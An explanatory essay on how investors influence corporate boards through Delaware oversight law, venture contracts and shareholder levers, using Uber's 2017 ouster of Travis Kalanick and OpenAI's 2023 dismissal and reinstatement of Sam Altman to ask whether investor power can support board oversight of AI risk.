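# How investors influence company boards, and what that means for the oversight of AI risk

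## How investors can influence a board

A board of directors is elected or appointed to oversee a company, and it can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Large companies typically have around ten directors, most of whom have other jobs. They meet several times a year, read papers prepared by management, and vote on a fairly short list of matters. These include mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive, according to *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Chancellor Allen, 1996), the Delaware ruling on which most of the law of board oversight rests. Officers and employees decide nearly everything else, and the board may never hear of it.

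Investors give a company money and in return get some say over who sits on its board and what the board does. How much say they get depends on what they bought. This matters for artificial intelligence because the board of a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) is one of the few bodies that can tell its chief executive to stop. AI risk oversight is a board's work of learning about, questioning and, where needed, stopping anything its company does with AI that could cause serious harm. Investors' powers over boards developed to protect investors' money, and it is an open question whether those powers can also support AI risk oversight.

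### Who chooses directors, and what directors owe

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets most of the rules. Shareholders elect directors, usually every year and with one vote per share, though some companies have dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others and founders keep control. Shareholders usually vote by proxy, meaning through an agent, rather than attend the meeting. Holders of a majority of the votes can generally also remove a director, but at companies with staggered terms, where only a third of the board stands for election each year, they generally need a cause such as misconduct. At private companies, a contract among the shareholders typically divides the seats between the founders and the investors who led each funding round.

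Every director owes a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. Care means becoming informed and thinking before making a decision. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of the director's own and those of whoever put them on the board. In a public benefit corporation, directors must also balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

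Delaware's statute gives the job of running a company to its board rather than its shareholders, partly because thousands of holders who trade in and out every day cannot negotiate a contract or keep a secret. Allen added that investors who spread their money over many companies can afford for each one to take risks, but directors would stop taking them if they had to pay for the losses themselves. Courts therefore apply the business judgment rule, under which a judge reviews how directors reached a decision, not whether it was a good one. Even a decision that a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" brings no liability if the directors used a rational process or acted in good faith. Allen wrote that shareholders who wanted better judgment "should have elected other directors."

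The same deference applies when a board dismisses its chief executive. In a 2026 Delaware court opinion, the judge upheld three directors' decisions to suspend and then dismiss a chief executive for his long resistance to board oversight, even though he had proved to be a good operator.

A shareholder who thinks a company is taking a reckless risk cannot order the board to stop, and will rarely persuade a judge to order it. The one partial exception is a claim that the board exercised no oversight at all.

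### The duty to oversee risk

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal prosecutors charged that it had paid doctors to refer patients, disguising some of the money as research grants and consulting fees, and the affair cost the company about $250 million. Shareholders then sued the directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), arguing that they should have noticed the payments. The directors could point to a 1963 case, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage".

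Allen read that older case narrowly. He held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that will bring important facts to the board in time. They may use their own business judgment to decide how detailed it should be. They would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system at all. He called this test "quite high" and argued that a lower one would discourage qualified people from serving on boards. Caremark's directors passed it easily because they had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and legal advice that the contracts were lawful. Allen approved a settlement under which they paid nothing.

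The duty had little effect for more than twenty years before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholders' suit that a lower court had dismissed. The suit concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died. According to the court, the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. The suit alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee that dealt with food safety and no regular process requiring management to report on it, as summarised by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2019). Managers were complying with at least some food regulations, but this did not protect the directors, because the duty belongs to the board itself. For a company that sells only ice cream, food safety is "mission critical", and the board has to try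 to set up its own system for monitoring it.

*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) sets out the two parts of the current duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system for legal compliance and other key risks, and they must not ignore, in bad faith, clear warnings ("red flags") from that system or anyone else.

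The hard part is proving bad faith. Delaware lets companies' charters exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so plaintiffs have to show disloyalty, which here means that directors knew they were neglecting their job. Plaintiffs must usually also persuade a judge, before seeing most of the evidence, that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members. The Boeing ruling of August 2026 shows how much this protects a board that follows proper oversight procedures, even when the results are poor. In 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in mid-air because workers had not put back four bolts. Boeing had already had two fatal crashes and spent years making promises to regulators, and a federal audit after the panel accident listed 97 alleged breaches of the rules. Shareholders filed 95 pages of allegations that directors had seen the warnings. The judge dismissed the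 case, writing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Two board committees on safety had met regularly, safety had come up at every board meeting, and she saw the troubling reports as a sign that the system was working.

Yim and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 case against the directors of Regions Bank, who allegedly put off ending an unlawful practice for a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. The judge let the claim go forward. Failing to fix a problem that the board discusses every quarter generally does not look like bad faith, but choosing profit over a known legal duty does.

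Shareholders rarely even get to trial. Meta's shareholders did in July 2025, with an $8 billion claim. It was perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company, according to a piece on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Blue Bell case went to trial in early 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. When that trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors "highly probable", although their testimony about the company's reporting system had drawn some skepticism from the court.

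As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects judges to ask whether directors made a sustained effort to understand what the system did and whether anyone reviewed it periodically, rather than to assess the quality of the algorithm. For a company whose whole business is building AI models, the safety of those models would probably count as mission critical.

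However, Delaware judges have generally confined liability to legal compliance risks and left out business risks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. Blue Bell broke the law by selling contaminated food, but some of what people fear from advanced AI may break no specific law until the harm is done, and a suit over it would have to overcome that limit. The claim also belongs to the company, so it covers only the company's losses, which could be small compared with everyone else's. Delaware law therefore seems to give an AI developer's directors a strong reason to set up a committee and receive reports, but only a weak one to act on what the reports contain.

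### What different investors hold and want

Venture funds buy shares in young private companies. These are mostly preferred shares, which are paid before ordinary shares if the company is sold and usually come with contractual rights. A fund typically has about ten years to return money to its backers. It needs a few of its companies to grow enormously and then be sold or listed on a stock exchange, and it can tolerate most of the others failing.

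Corporate investors are companies that buy stakes in other companies, often to gain technology or a customer as well as a financial return. Their rights can be extensive. Alcon Research, an eye-care company, held preferred stock in the cell-therapy firm Aurion Biotech and could name directors and veto major corporate actions. A minority shareholder sued for $700 million over how Alcon had consolidated its control, and a Delaware judge dismissed the whole suit in June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

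Activist funds buy a stake in a listed company, often only a few percent, and campaign for a change they expect to raise the share price. Pension funds and sovereign funds (which invest a state's savings) have obligations lasting decades and spread their money across thousands of companies. Index fund managers invest in even more companies. Their funds hold every company in a market index in proportion to its size, so the managers cannot sell a company they dislike. They also compete on low fees, which leaves little to spend on watching any single board.

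The last two groups come closest to being a universal owner, an investor so widely diversified that it loses money when one company harms others. Suppose an AI developer's model causes a wave of cyberattacks. A venture fund with a large stake in the developer loses at most that stake, and might have made fifty times its money if the model had succeeded. A pension fund also owns part of the banks and hospitals under attack, so in principle it has a financial reason to prefer caution that the venture fund lacks. However, it owns some of the developer as well, and its share of the benefit from pressing for caution may be too small to justify the cost of doing so alone.

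Large diversified investors use votes, meetings and public statements to influence the companies they invest in, a practice called stewardship. Many publish governance priorities, which list what they expect of boards, and use them to guide their meetings and votes. Some also rely on a proxy adviser, a firm such as ISS or Glass Lewis that recommends how to vote.

### The levers, from the boardroom outwards

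The most direct way for an investor to influence a board is to have a seat on it, which requires either a contractual right to name a director or enough votes to elect one. That director gets full information but has only one vote among several, so they can make the board discuss an issue but can seldom decide the outcome.

A board observer may attend meetings and see board papers but has no vote. Investors get the right to appoint an observer by contract. This right only requires the company to share information, and companies often reserve the power to exclude observers while lawyers are giving advice.

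A protective provision is a contract or charter term that bars the company from certain acts without the consent of named investors. Investors need bargaining power when they invest to negotiate one. It lets them block a sale of the company or a new class of shares, which a lone director cannot do, but it does not let them force the company to act.

Conditions on funding work only when the company needs money and the investor is prepared to refuse it. Before investing, the investor can secure almost any change the board would rather accept than lose the funding, including a new chief executive. Afterwards, the investor has only the powers preserved in the contract.

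The remaining methods are available mostly at listed companies. In a proxy contest, a shareholder nominates its own candidates to run against the board's, in a campaign that can cost millions of dollars. Candidates who get more votes than the board's replace existing directors, and a shareholder that wins enough seats gains control over who runs the company.

Any shareholder with voting rights can vote against a director without proposing a rival candidate. At many large companies, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, though the rest of the board may reject the offer. Directors rarely fail to win a majority. Those at S&P 500 companies averaged 96% support in 2026, according to Henderson and Smith in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*. Chairs of nominating committees averaged 92%. Chairs of audit, risk and technology committees, who are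 the most likely to oversee AI risk, averaged 97%, so investors were not yet opposing many of them for any reason.

A shareholder proposal is a request, usually not binding, that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. US rules have let investors with as little as $2,000 of stock file one if they have held it for three years. A proposal can make shareholders' views public through the vote, though the board may ignore the result at the risk of some damage to its reputation. Where insiders hold many of the votes, the more informative figure is independent support, which is the share in favour when insiders' votes are excluded. Henderson and Smith found that around 300 proposals reached a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 43% fewer than in 2024, and that environmental and social proposals averaged 15% support, compared with 33% for governance proposals.

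Engagement is private discussion between an investor and a company's directors or managers, aimed at changing what the company does. The investor needs a stake large enough that the company will agree to talk. Engagement can't force a change by itself, and it works to the extent that the board worries about what the investor might do next. Some large investors have grown more cautious about engagement since US regulators issued new guidance in 2025 on when such talks count as seeking influence.

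Finally, investors can sell their shares. This requires only a buyer, though private companies often restrict sales. One sale rarely forces a board to do anything, but many together can lower the share price and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. An investor who sells their whole stake also gives up every other way of influencing the board.

### Oversight of growth plans

Investors most routinely influence how fast a company expands. In a private company, the investors' contract often requires the board, sometimes including the investors' own director, to approve the annual budget. A company that wants to spend well beyond the budget has to go back to the board and explain why.

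Funding in stages gives investors even more influence. An investor might promise $100 million, pay $40 million at once, and release the rest when the company reaches agreed milestones. A company that misses a milestone has to renegotiate with less cash in the bank. The right to approve new share issues gives investors similar influence over a longer period. Each issue shrinks existing shareholders' percentage stakes and may bring in new investors with stronger rights, so early investors commonly insist on a veto over new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. When a company must keep raising money because it spends more than it earns, that veto gives them influence over how fast the company moves.

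Shareholders of listed companies have fewer ways to influence a board. They may have to approve an increase in the number of shares the company can issue, but they do not vote on capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as factories or data centres). They can ask about this spending on earnings calls or in private meetings, and vote against directors whose answers they dislike.

Much of a frontier AI developer's growth plan is a plan to buy computing power for training and running models. A director who approves the budget is therefore also approving, roughly, how soon the next model arrives and how many people will be testing it. An investor could make a finished safety evaluation the milestone that releases the next payment. But investors normally choose product and revenue milestones, which push towards an earlier launch, so more investor control over growth could easily mean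 less caution. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warned that new investors who care more about profit could gradually shift an AI company away from safety ("mission drift"), and that commercial pressure might lead companies to cut corners.

### What AI risk oversight would involve

Schuett and colleagues regard the decision to deploy a model as one of the most important points at which governance can reduce risk. They argue that a company should ideally look for dangerous failures before release and stop the release if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

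Imagine a developer that plans to launch a model in two weeks. Its testers report that the model is noticeably better than the previous one at helping with a dangerous kind of laboratory work. They want six more weeks to find out how much better it is and whether the safeguards work. A competitor has already launched, and the company is using the planned release to raise money.

Whether the board has any part in this depends on arrangements made months earlier. If the testers report only to the executive in charge of the launch, the directors may first learn of the problem from the news. Schuett and colleagues note that part-time directors depend on what management tells them, and suggest a dedicated risk committee and a chief risk officer to help the board act. A board that gets the report can ask what level of danger the company had ruled out in advance, whether anyone outside the company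 has checked the result, and whether a few vetted customers could have the model first. It can then approve, restrict or delay the launch.

Overseeing AI risk also requires directors who can understand what they are told about it. Henderson and Smith report that by 2026, 37% of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with a background in AI, up from 11% four years earlier, but only 5% of all directors had such experience. Only 17% of those boards had a technology committee. Most companies assigned AI to an existing committee, usually audit.

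The business judgment rule would very probably protect the directors whichever way they voted, provided they had informed themselves and acted in good faith. If they gave up six weeks of revenue for further tests, a shareholder who sued over the lost sales would almost certainly fail. If they listened to the testers and still launched on schedule, a shareholder who sued after an accident would probably fail too, unless the launch broke a law.

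## Uber, 2017: venture investors who held board seats

In June 2017 Travis Kalanick, co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned after five of its investors asked him to. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark and a member of Uber's board, led the campaign. The five investors did not hold a majority of the votes or control the board, and a year earlier Benchmark had agreed to a change that made Kalanick much harder to remove.

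### What the contract gives an investor

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 American companies, most from the late 1990s. In 204 of the 213, investors bought convertible preferred stock. In the standard version, when the company is sold, an investor can either take the original money back ahead of ordinary shareholders or convert to ordinary shares. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for preferred shares that convert into 20% of a company. If the company sells for $20 million, the fund takes its $10 million back, because 20% would be only $4 million. If it sells for $500 million, the fund converts and collects $100 million. The fund's possible gain is unlimited, but it can't lose more than the $10 million it invested.

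Founders and investors bargain over board seats separately from the price. Investors in the sample typically held about half of a company's equity and founders 30%, but investors had a board majority in only 25% of rounds and founders in 14%. In the other 61% neither side had a majority, usually because the board included outside directors whom both had to agree on. The parties set out who can name directors in a voting agreement, in which each major shareholder promises to vote for the directors the others have a right to name, so an investor with 5% of the votes can be sure of a seat.

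Many contracts shift power towards investors when a company does badly. Investors held a majority of shareholder votes in 53% of rounds if the company met all its targets and in 69% if it missed them. In one case they would take voting control from the founder if profits fell below an agreed figure. In 18% of rounds they could also gain board seats, but almost always only if the company failed to pay a dividend or buy back shares as promised. None of the 213 contracts tied control of the board to non-financial performance, which would presumably include a safety failure.

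Investors also held back some of the money. In the median round, they committed $4.5 million and paid $3.6 million at the start, and in two rounds they paid only 5% up front. In about 15% of rounds, they made later payments conditional, more often on something the company had to do than on its financial results.

Protective provisions only let investors block decisions, so investors who want to start a sale or replace a chief executive need votes on the board, as Ewens and Malenko (2025) stress in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*. Investors without a board majority have sometimes had to buy the other directors' support for a sale by giving up part of the payout they were owed ahead of other shareholders.

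Contracts usually also entitle larger investors to regular accounts and the annual budget. Most of an investor's special rights are temporary. In 95% of the rounds that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the preferred shares automatically became ordinary shares if the company listed on a stock exchange at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid. The investors then lost their special powers over the board.

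### How funding rounds shift the majority

Ewens and Malenko tracked the boards of 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017, using filings that companies make when they raise private money. After the second funding round, the median board had two founders or other executives, two investors, and one independent director with ties to neither side. The table shows how an invented company's board would change through that stage and beyond if each round added one investor seat and the founders kept theirs.

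| Funding round | Founders | Investors | Independent | Who wins if founders and investors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | The founders |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 1 | Whichever side the independent director joins |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 | The investors, if the independent joins them; otherwise a tie |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 | 1 | The investors |

Founders controlled just under half of startup boards after the first round of funding, and investors controlled a fifth. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62%. Boards usually went through a stage in between when neither side had a majority. Ewens and Malenko think independent directors mediate, so that each side can trust the other not to abuse its power later. As evidence, they found that a first-round board was 19% more likely to include an independent director if one of the investors had a record of replacing chief executives.

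However, founders have been keeping control for longer. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round among start-ups that first raised venture money in 2003, compared with about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. This seems to be partly because founders needed investors less. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, internet start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers. In the industries that benefited most, investor control of first-round boards fell by about a quarter compared with other industries.

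Frontier AI developers are in the opposite position, since they need enormous amounts of computing power and therefore of capital. This need should give their investors a lot of control, but a founder can refuse to give up board seats when many other investors are waiting. (OpenAI's investors had no vote on its board in 2023, despite the billions they had provided.) Uber's founder was in a similarly strong position in 2016.

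### The three extra seats

Much of what is known about Uber's board comes from the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that Benchmark filed when it later sued Kalanick, so it is one side's account. Until mid-2016 Uber's board had eight voting seats. Benchmark, the investment firm TPG and a company linked to Uber's co-founder Garrett Camp each named one director, and Kalanick held a fourth seat as chief executive. The remaining four were filled by holders of a special class of shares, which carried ten votes each, according to The Fiscal Times. Kalanick and his allies owned most of that class.

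In May 2016 an Uber officer asked the directors and main investors to approve amendments. These added three board seats and required everyone who had signed the voting agreement to elect Kalanick's choices to those seats. Benchmark signed, and so did Gurley as a director. Benchmark still had one seat, now out of eleven, while Kalanick and his allies could fill eight.

Benchmark could have prevented this. It held about 20% of all votes and 36% of the preferred shareholders' votes, and by its own account neither the charter change nor the new voting agreement would have passed without its consent. It agreed to them because Uber seemed to be doing very well and Kalanick's reports were glowing. It later argued that he had fraudulently obtained the seats by hiding information that would have made it refuse.

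In April 2016 Uber's board considered buying Otto, a self-driving vehicle start-up run by a former Google engineer, for an estimated $680 million. Uber had already hired a forensic firm to check whether the engineer and four colleagues had kept Google files. According to a court filing by Uber, the engineer told Kalanick in March that he had five discs of Google information. The forensic firm produced interim findings in April. Benchmark alleged that Kalanick told the board about neither the discs nor the findings, while repeatedly praising the deal to Gurley. If that is right, Gurley had a legal right to the information as a director but did not know it existed.

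### The scandals and the Holder review

Uber's problems became public in early 2017. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described sexual harassment at the company and its personnel department's indifference. Days later Waymo, which had grown out of Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber and alleged that Otto's founder had taken 14,000 confidential files. In March the New York Times reported that Uber had for years used software called Greyball to hide its cars from officials trying to enforce local rules. In June news outlets reported that an Uber executive had obtained the medical records of a woman whom one of its drivers had raped in India in 2014.

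The day after Fowler's post, Uber hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. They held more than 200 interviews and searched databases of over three million documents. Their recommendations, which Uber published on 13 June, included giving some of Kalanick's duties to others, adding independent directors, appointing an independent chair and setting up a board committee on ethics and culture. They also suggested that compliance staff or the internal auditor report directly to the audit committee, so that serious problems could reach directors without passing through the chief executive. The board unanimously adopted all the recommendations.

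This was more or less what a board is supposed to do, but it left Kalanick in his job. Under the review's plan, a new chief operating officer would work alongside him. TechCentral reported that he took indefinite leave after a contentious board meeting. By then, Gurley had spent weeks organising stronger action.

### The letter of June 2017

On 20 June two Benchmark partners handed Kalanick a letter at a Chicago hotel on behalf of Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments. Together the firms held about 40% of Uber's votes and 28% of its stock. The full text appears in Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019). The investors wanted Kalanick to resign immediately and permanently, and to fill two of his three extra seats with independent directors whom the whole board supported. They also asked for a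 search committee with an independent chair to find his successor, and for a properly qualified chief financial officer, which they said Uber had deliberately done without for over two years.

Kalanick resigned that evening, though it isn't obvious why he had to. Forty percent of the votes is not a majority, and Axios pointed out in *Uber after Travis* that he technically controlled the board as long as Camp and another early colleague, Ryan Graves, stood by him. He most likely wanted to avoid a fight with several of his largest shareholders in the middle of a scandal, with an uncertain result. Benchmark said in its complaint that, in return for his promises about the board, it had refrained from suing him for fraud and from joining other large shareholders in a public effort to remove him.

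So Benchmark's seat did not supply the votes to dismiss Kalanick, though it probably helped Gurley understand the company and organise the other four firms. The pressure came from the size of the five firms' combined stake and from what they might do next. Fidelity could add to that pressure without having a director on the board. The five firms acted without most of Uber's other investors, who heard about the letter from the press.

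### The lawsuit and the SoftBank deal

Two days after resigning, Kalanick gave up the seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three seats created in 2016. He had promised that the other two would go to independent people, each approved by all but one of the directors. When Benchmark sent him an amended voting agreement with those terms, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

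Benchmark sued Kalanick in Delaware on 10 August, asking the court to cancel the three seats and return the board to eight seats. Kalanick called the claim "a fabrication" and, as Fortune (2017) reported, accused the firm of plotting against him just after his mother's death. He used the seats despite the suit, and by early October he had appointed Ursula Burns and John Thain, two former chief executives of large companies.

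An investment offer from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, did reduce Kalanick's power. SoftBank wanted a large stake in Uber, and on 3 October 2017 the board approved the investment along with governance changes. Fortune's *Uber's Board Approves Huge Investment While Reducing Founder Kalanick's Influence* (2017) lists these as one vote per share for everyone, a board of 17 instead of 11, an independent chair, and two seats for SoftBank. The changes would take effect only if the purchase went through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group* (2018).

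The SoftBank deal closed in January 2018. Only $1.25 billion went to Uber. The rest, around $8 billion, bought shares from existing investors and employees at a price that valued the company at $48 billion, 30% below its previous valuation. Fortune's *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes* (2018) reported that many holders wanted to sell more than SoftBank would take. They had been unable to cash out because Uber was private, and better board governance was one of the conditions for doing so. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his stake for about $1.4 billion. He stayed on the board, but the three seats he had controlled were now three of 17, and the shares that had given him influence had lost their extra votes.

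Benchmark had agreed to drop its suit once the deal closed, so the court never ruled on whether the 2016 seats were valid. The suit may still have helped in negotiations, as something Benchmark could offer to drop. But the new investment achieved in about three months what Benchmark had failed to achieve through its board seat, votes and lawyers.

### Whether an investor's attention makes a difference

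*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) examines whether investors usually influence the companies they back, which one famous case can't show. Investors pick companies that look likely to succeed anyway, so statistics on venture-backed companies can't show it either. The paper therefore looks at new airline routes that shorten the journey between a venture firm and a company it has already invested in. These routes make it easier for the firm to visit but don't affect its choice of company.

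In 1988, for instance, Delta began flying directly from Boston to Salt Lake City, which made it easier for a venture firm near Boston to visit Anesta, a drug company it had backed in Utah. The researchers compared companies like Anesta, before and after such a change, with companies whose investors' journeys had not changed. They also allowed for booms in either city, because a boom might both attract a new flight and help local companies. The journey became shorter for 1,131 pairs of investor and company, by an average of about two hours per round trip.

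Patents rose by about 3% and citations per patent by about 6%. The chance that the company would go public or be sold for a substantial sum in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points. These effects came mainly from lead investors, who do most of the supervising. In a separate survey of 306 venture investors, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at their companies.

These effects are respectable for such a small change in convenience, and they are good evidence that investors' involvement makes a difference. But Bernstein and colleagues measured outcomes that investors want, and did not look at accidents, lawbreaking or harm to customers. A company could easily produce more patents and go public sooner while becoming more dangerous.

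### Uber as a model for AI risk

The biggest problem with relying on investors like Uber's is that they may act too late. Uber was using Greyball by 2014, and the Indian medical records date from the same year. Benchmark agreed to the extra seats in 2016 and kept backing Kalanick in public for some time. The investors wrote their letter only after months of bad press, warning that Uber's operations and reputation would keep eroding. Uber could survive the delay, though its valuation fell and it had to replace its chief executive. If an AI developer releases the weights of a model that can help people build biological weapons, it can't recall the weights by replacing its chief executive four months later.

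The investors' complaints about Uber also left out its most obvious AI risk, the safety of its self-driving cars. They mentioned the self-driving programme only in connection with the Waymo lawsuit, and none of their four demands concerned its safety. In March 2018, two months after the SoftBank deal closed, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Some people would go further and argue that investor directors make things worse by pushing for growth. The contracts give this some support. A fund that can lose only its stake has good reason to favour gambles with a large upside, even if they might hurt people outside the company. A director who owes loyalty to the whole company may resist that incentive, but works for an investment firm whose business depends on such gambles. SoftBank's new director at Uber, however, soon talked about which regions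 the company should concentrate on, which might have brought profits sooner.

The reply is that somebody has to be able to stop a chief executive, and investor directors are better placed than most. They see the board papers, often know the business well and, unlike an employee or a regulator, can threaten to withhold the next round of funding. In the earlier example of a developer whose testers want six more weeks before a launch, an investor's director could insist that the board hear from the testers and could seek the other directors' support. Investors also have a financial reason to do this if they think an accident would destroy the company.

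I would give this reply some weight where the chief executive has already lost the investors' trust, but not much before then. Gurley's seat did not get him the forensic findings on Otto, and a director who never hears from the testers can't insist that the company act on their findings. Speaking up early is also bad for an investor's business. Axios noted that the five firms had taken a big risk with their reputations, because founders choose whose money to accept and may avoid investors known for removing chief executives. Those firms acted after a public scandal, and an investor who forced out a popular AI founder over a harm that hadn't happened yet would find the decision much harder to explain.

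Outsiders also can't easily tell how often venture investors try, because their contracts and board discussions are normally private. The full text of the Uber letter came out only because a judge unsealed evidence in the Waymo case a year and a half later. A director who privately persuaded an AI company to delay a model would leave even less of a public record.

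## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: large investors without a vote on the board

By 2023 Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but it had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Five days later Altman was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

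Much of what is known about Microsoft's role comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, but warned that they are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2017 its founders thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) would cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. OpenAI's was to develop AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. The directors could therefore make a decision that cost investors large sums without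 breaching any duty to them. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors".

Investors had no vote on how OpenAI was managed, as Fortune (2025) explained. Their earnings were also capped, but the cap was high. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

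Microsoft got its influence by contract. It built OpenAI's supercomputers, was its exclusive cloud supplier and had a licence to sell products based on its models. A protective provision also let it block the subsidiary from merging, dissolving or changing its structure, because these steps needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. None of this let Microsoft choose a director or block the dismissal of a chief executive. The board could also end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

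Microsoft's money also affected OpenAI's daily business. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in 2022 that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million of revenue. She testified that Altman had called this goal important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. In January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was texting Altman about when ChatGPT would start charging subscribers. Two of OpenAI's directors, McCauley and Helen Toner, had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat but may have known more about the product than these two directors did.

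### The five days

By November 2023 the board had six members. McCauley, Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, all voted to dismiss Altman. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the other two members and did not vote.

The four directors told Altman he was fired at around noon on Friday 17 November and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had told Murati, whom they wanted as interim chief executive, only the night before. She warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company hours later. By that night OpenAI's head of research had also resigned.

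On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared the paperwork for a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, so that it would be ready to register on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match their pay and the shares they had been promised. Several venture investors were also pressing the board to bring Altman back.

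Altman negotiated with the board on Sunday, but it chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and his colleagues. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of three: D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce.

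### Funders or staff?

These events may show that funders can overrule a board they do not sit on, or that the staff decided the matter while the investors mostly watched. Pressure came from several sources at once.

The venture investors seem to have had the least influence. Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Tiger Global reportedly wanted Altman back, and investors drew up a list of possible new directors that included Taylor. But they had no votes, and two days of their lobbying did not stop the board from appointing Shear.

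Thrive's influence was less direct. It was about to lead a purchase of shares, many of them from employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, so employees had a financial reason to want him back. The sale went ahead after he returned. Nobody can say how many people signed the letter for that reason rather than out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board had treated him.

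Microsoft could have put strong pressure on OpenAI by threatening to withhold computing power. OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, and it could not quickly replace them. GeekWire's account of the court documents mentions no such threat, but even without one, the directors could see how dependent OpenAI was.

The job offer was different because Microsoft made it openly and it changed what employees could do. Without it, anyone who resigned would have had to find a new employer and perhaps give up valuable shares. The offer let hundreds of people threaten to move together to a company that already licensed OpenAI's technology. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was not his preference, and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors.

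The order of events suggests that the staff influenced the board more than Microsoft did. Resignations began on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything, and the board gave way only after nearly the whole company had threatened to leave. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". But the staff's letter came less than a day after Nadella's announcement, so the effects of the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer cannot be fully separated.

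Most likely, the employees' threat to leave forced the board to give in, and Microsoft made that threat believable. If the staff had been content under Shear, Microsoft would have had an empty subsidiary and a contract that gave it no say over who ran OpenAI. If Microsoft had stayed out, many employees would still have found good jobs, but at several different companies, and it would have been much harder for 745 people to make a credible threat to leave. So a funder probably can overturn a board like this one, as long as the staff already want the same thing.

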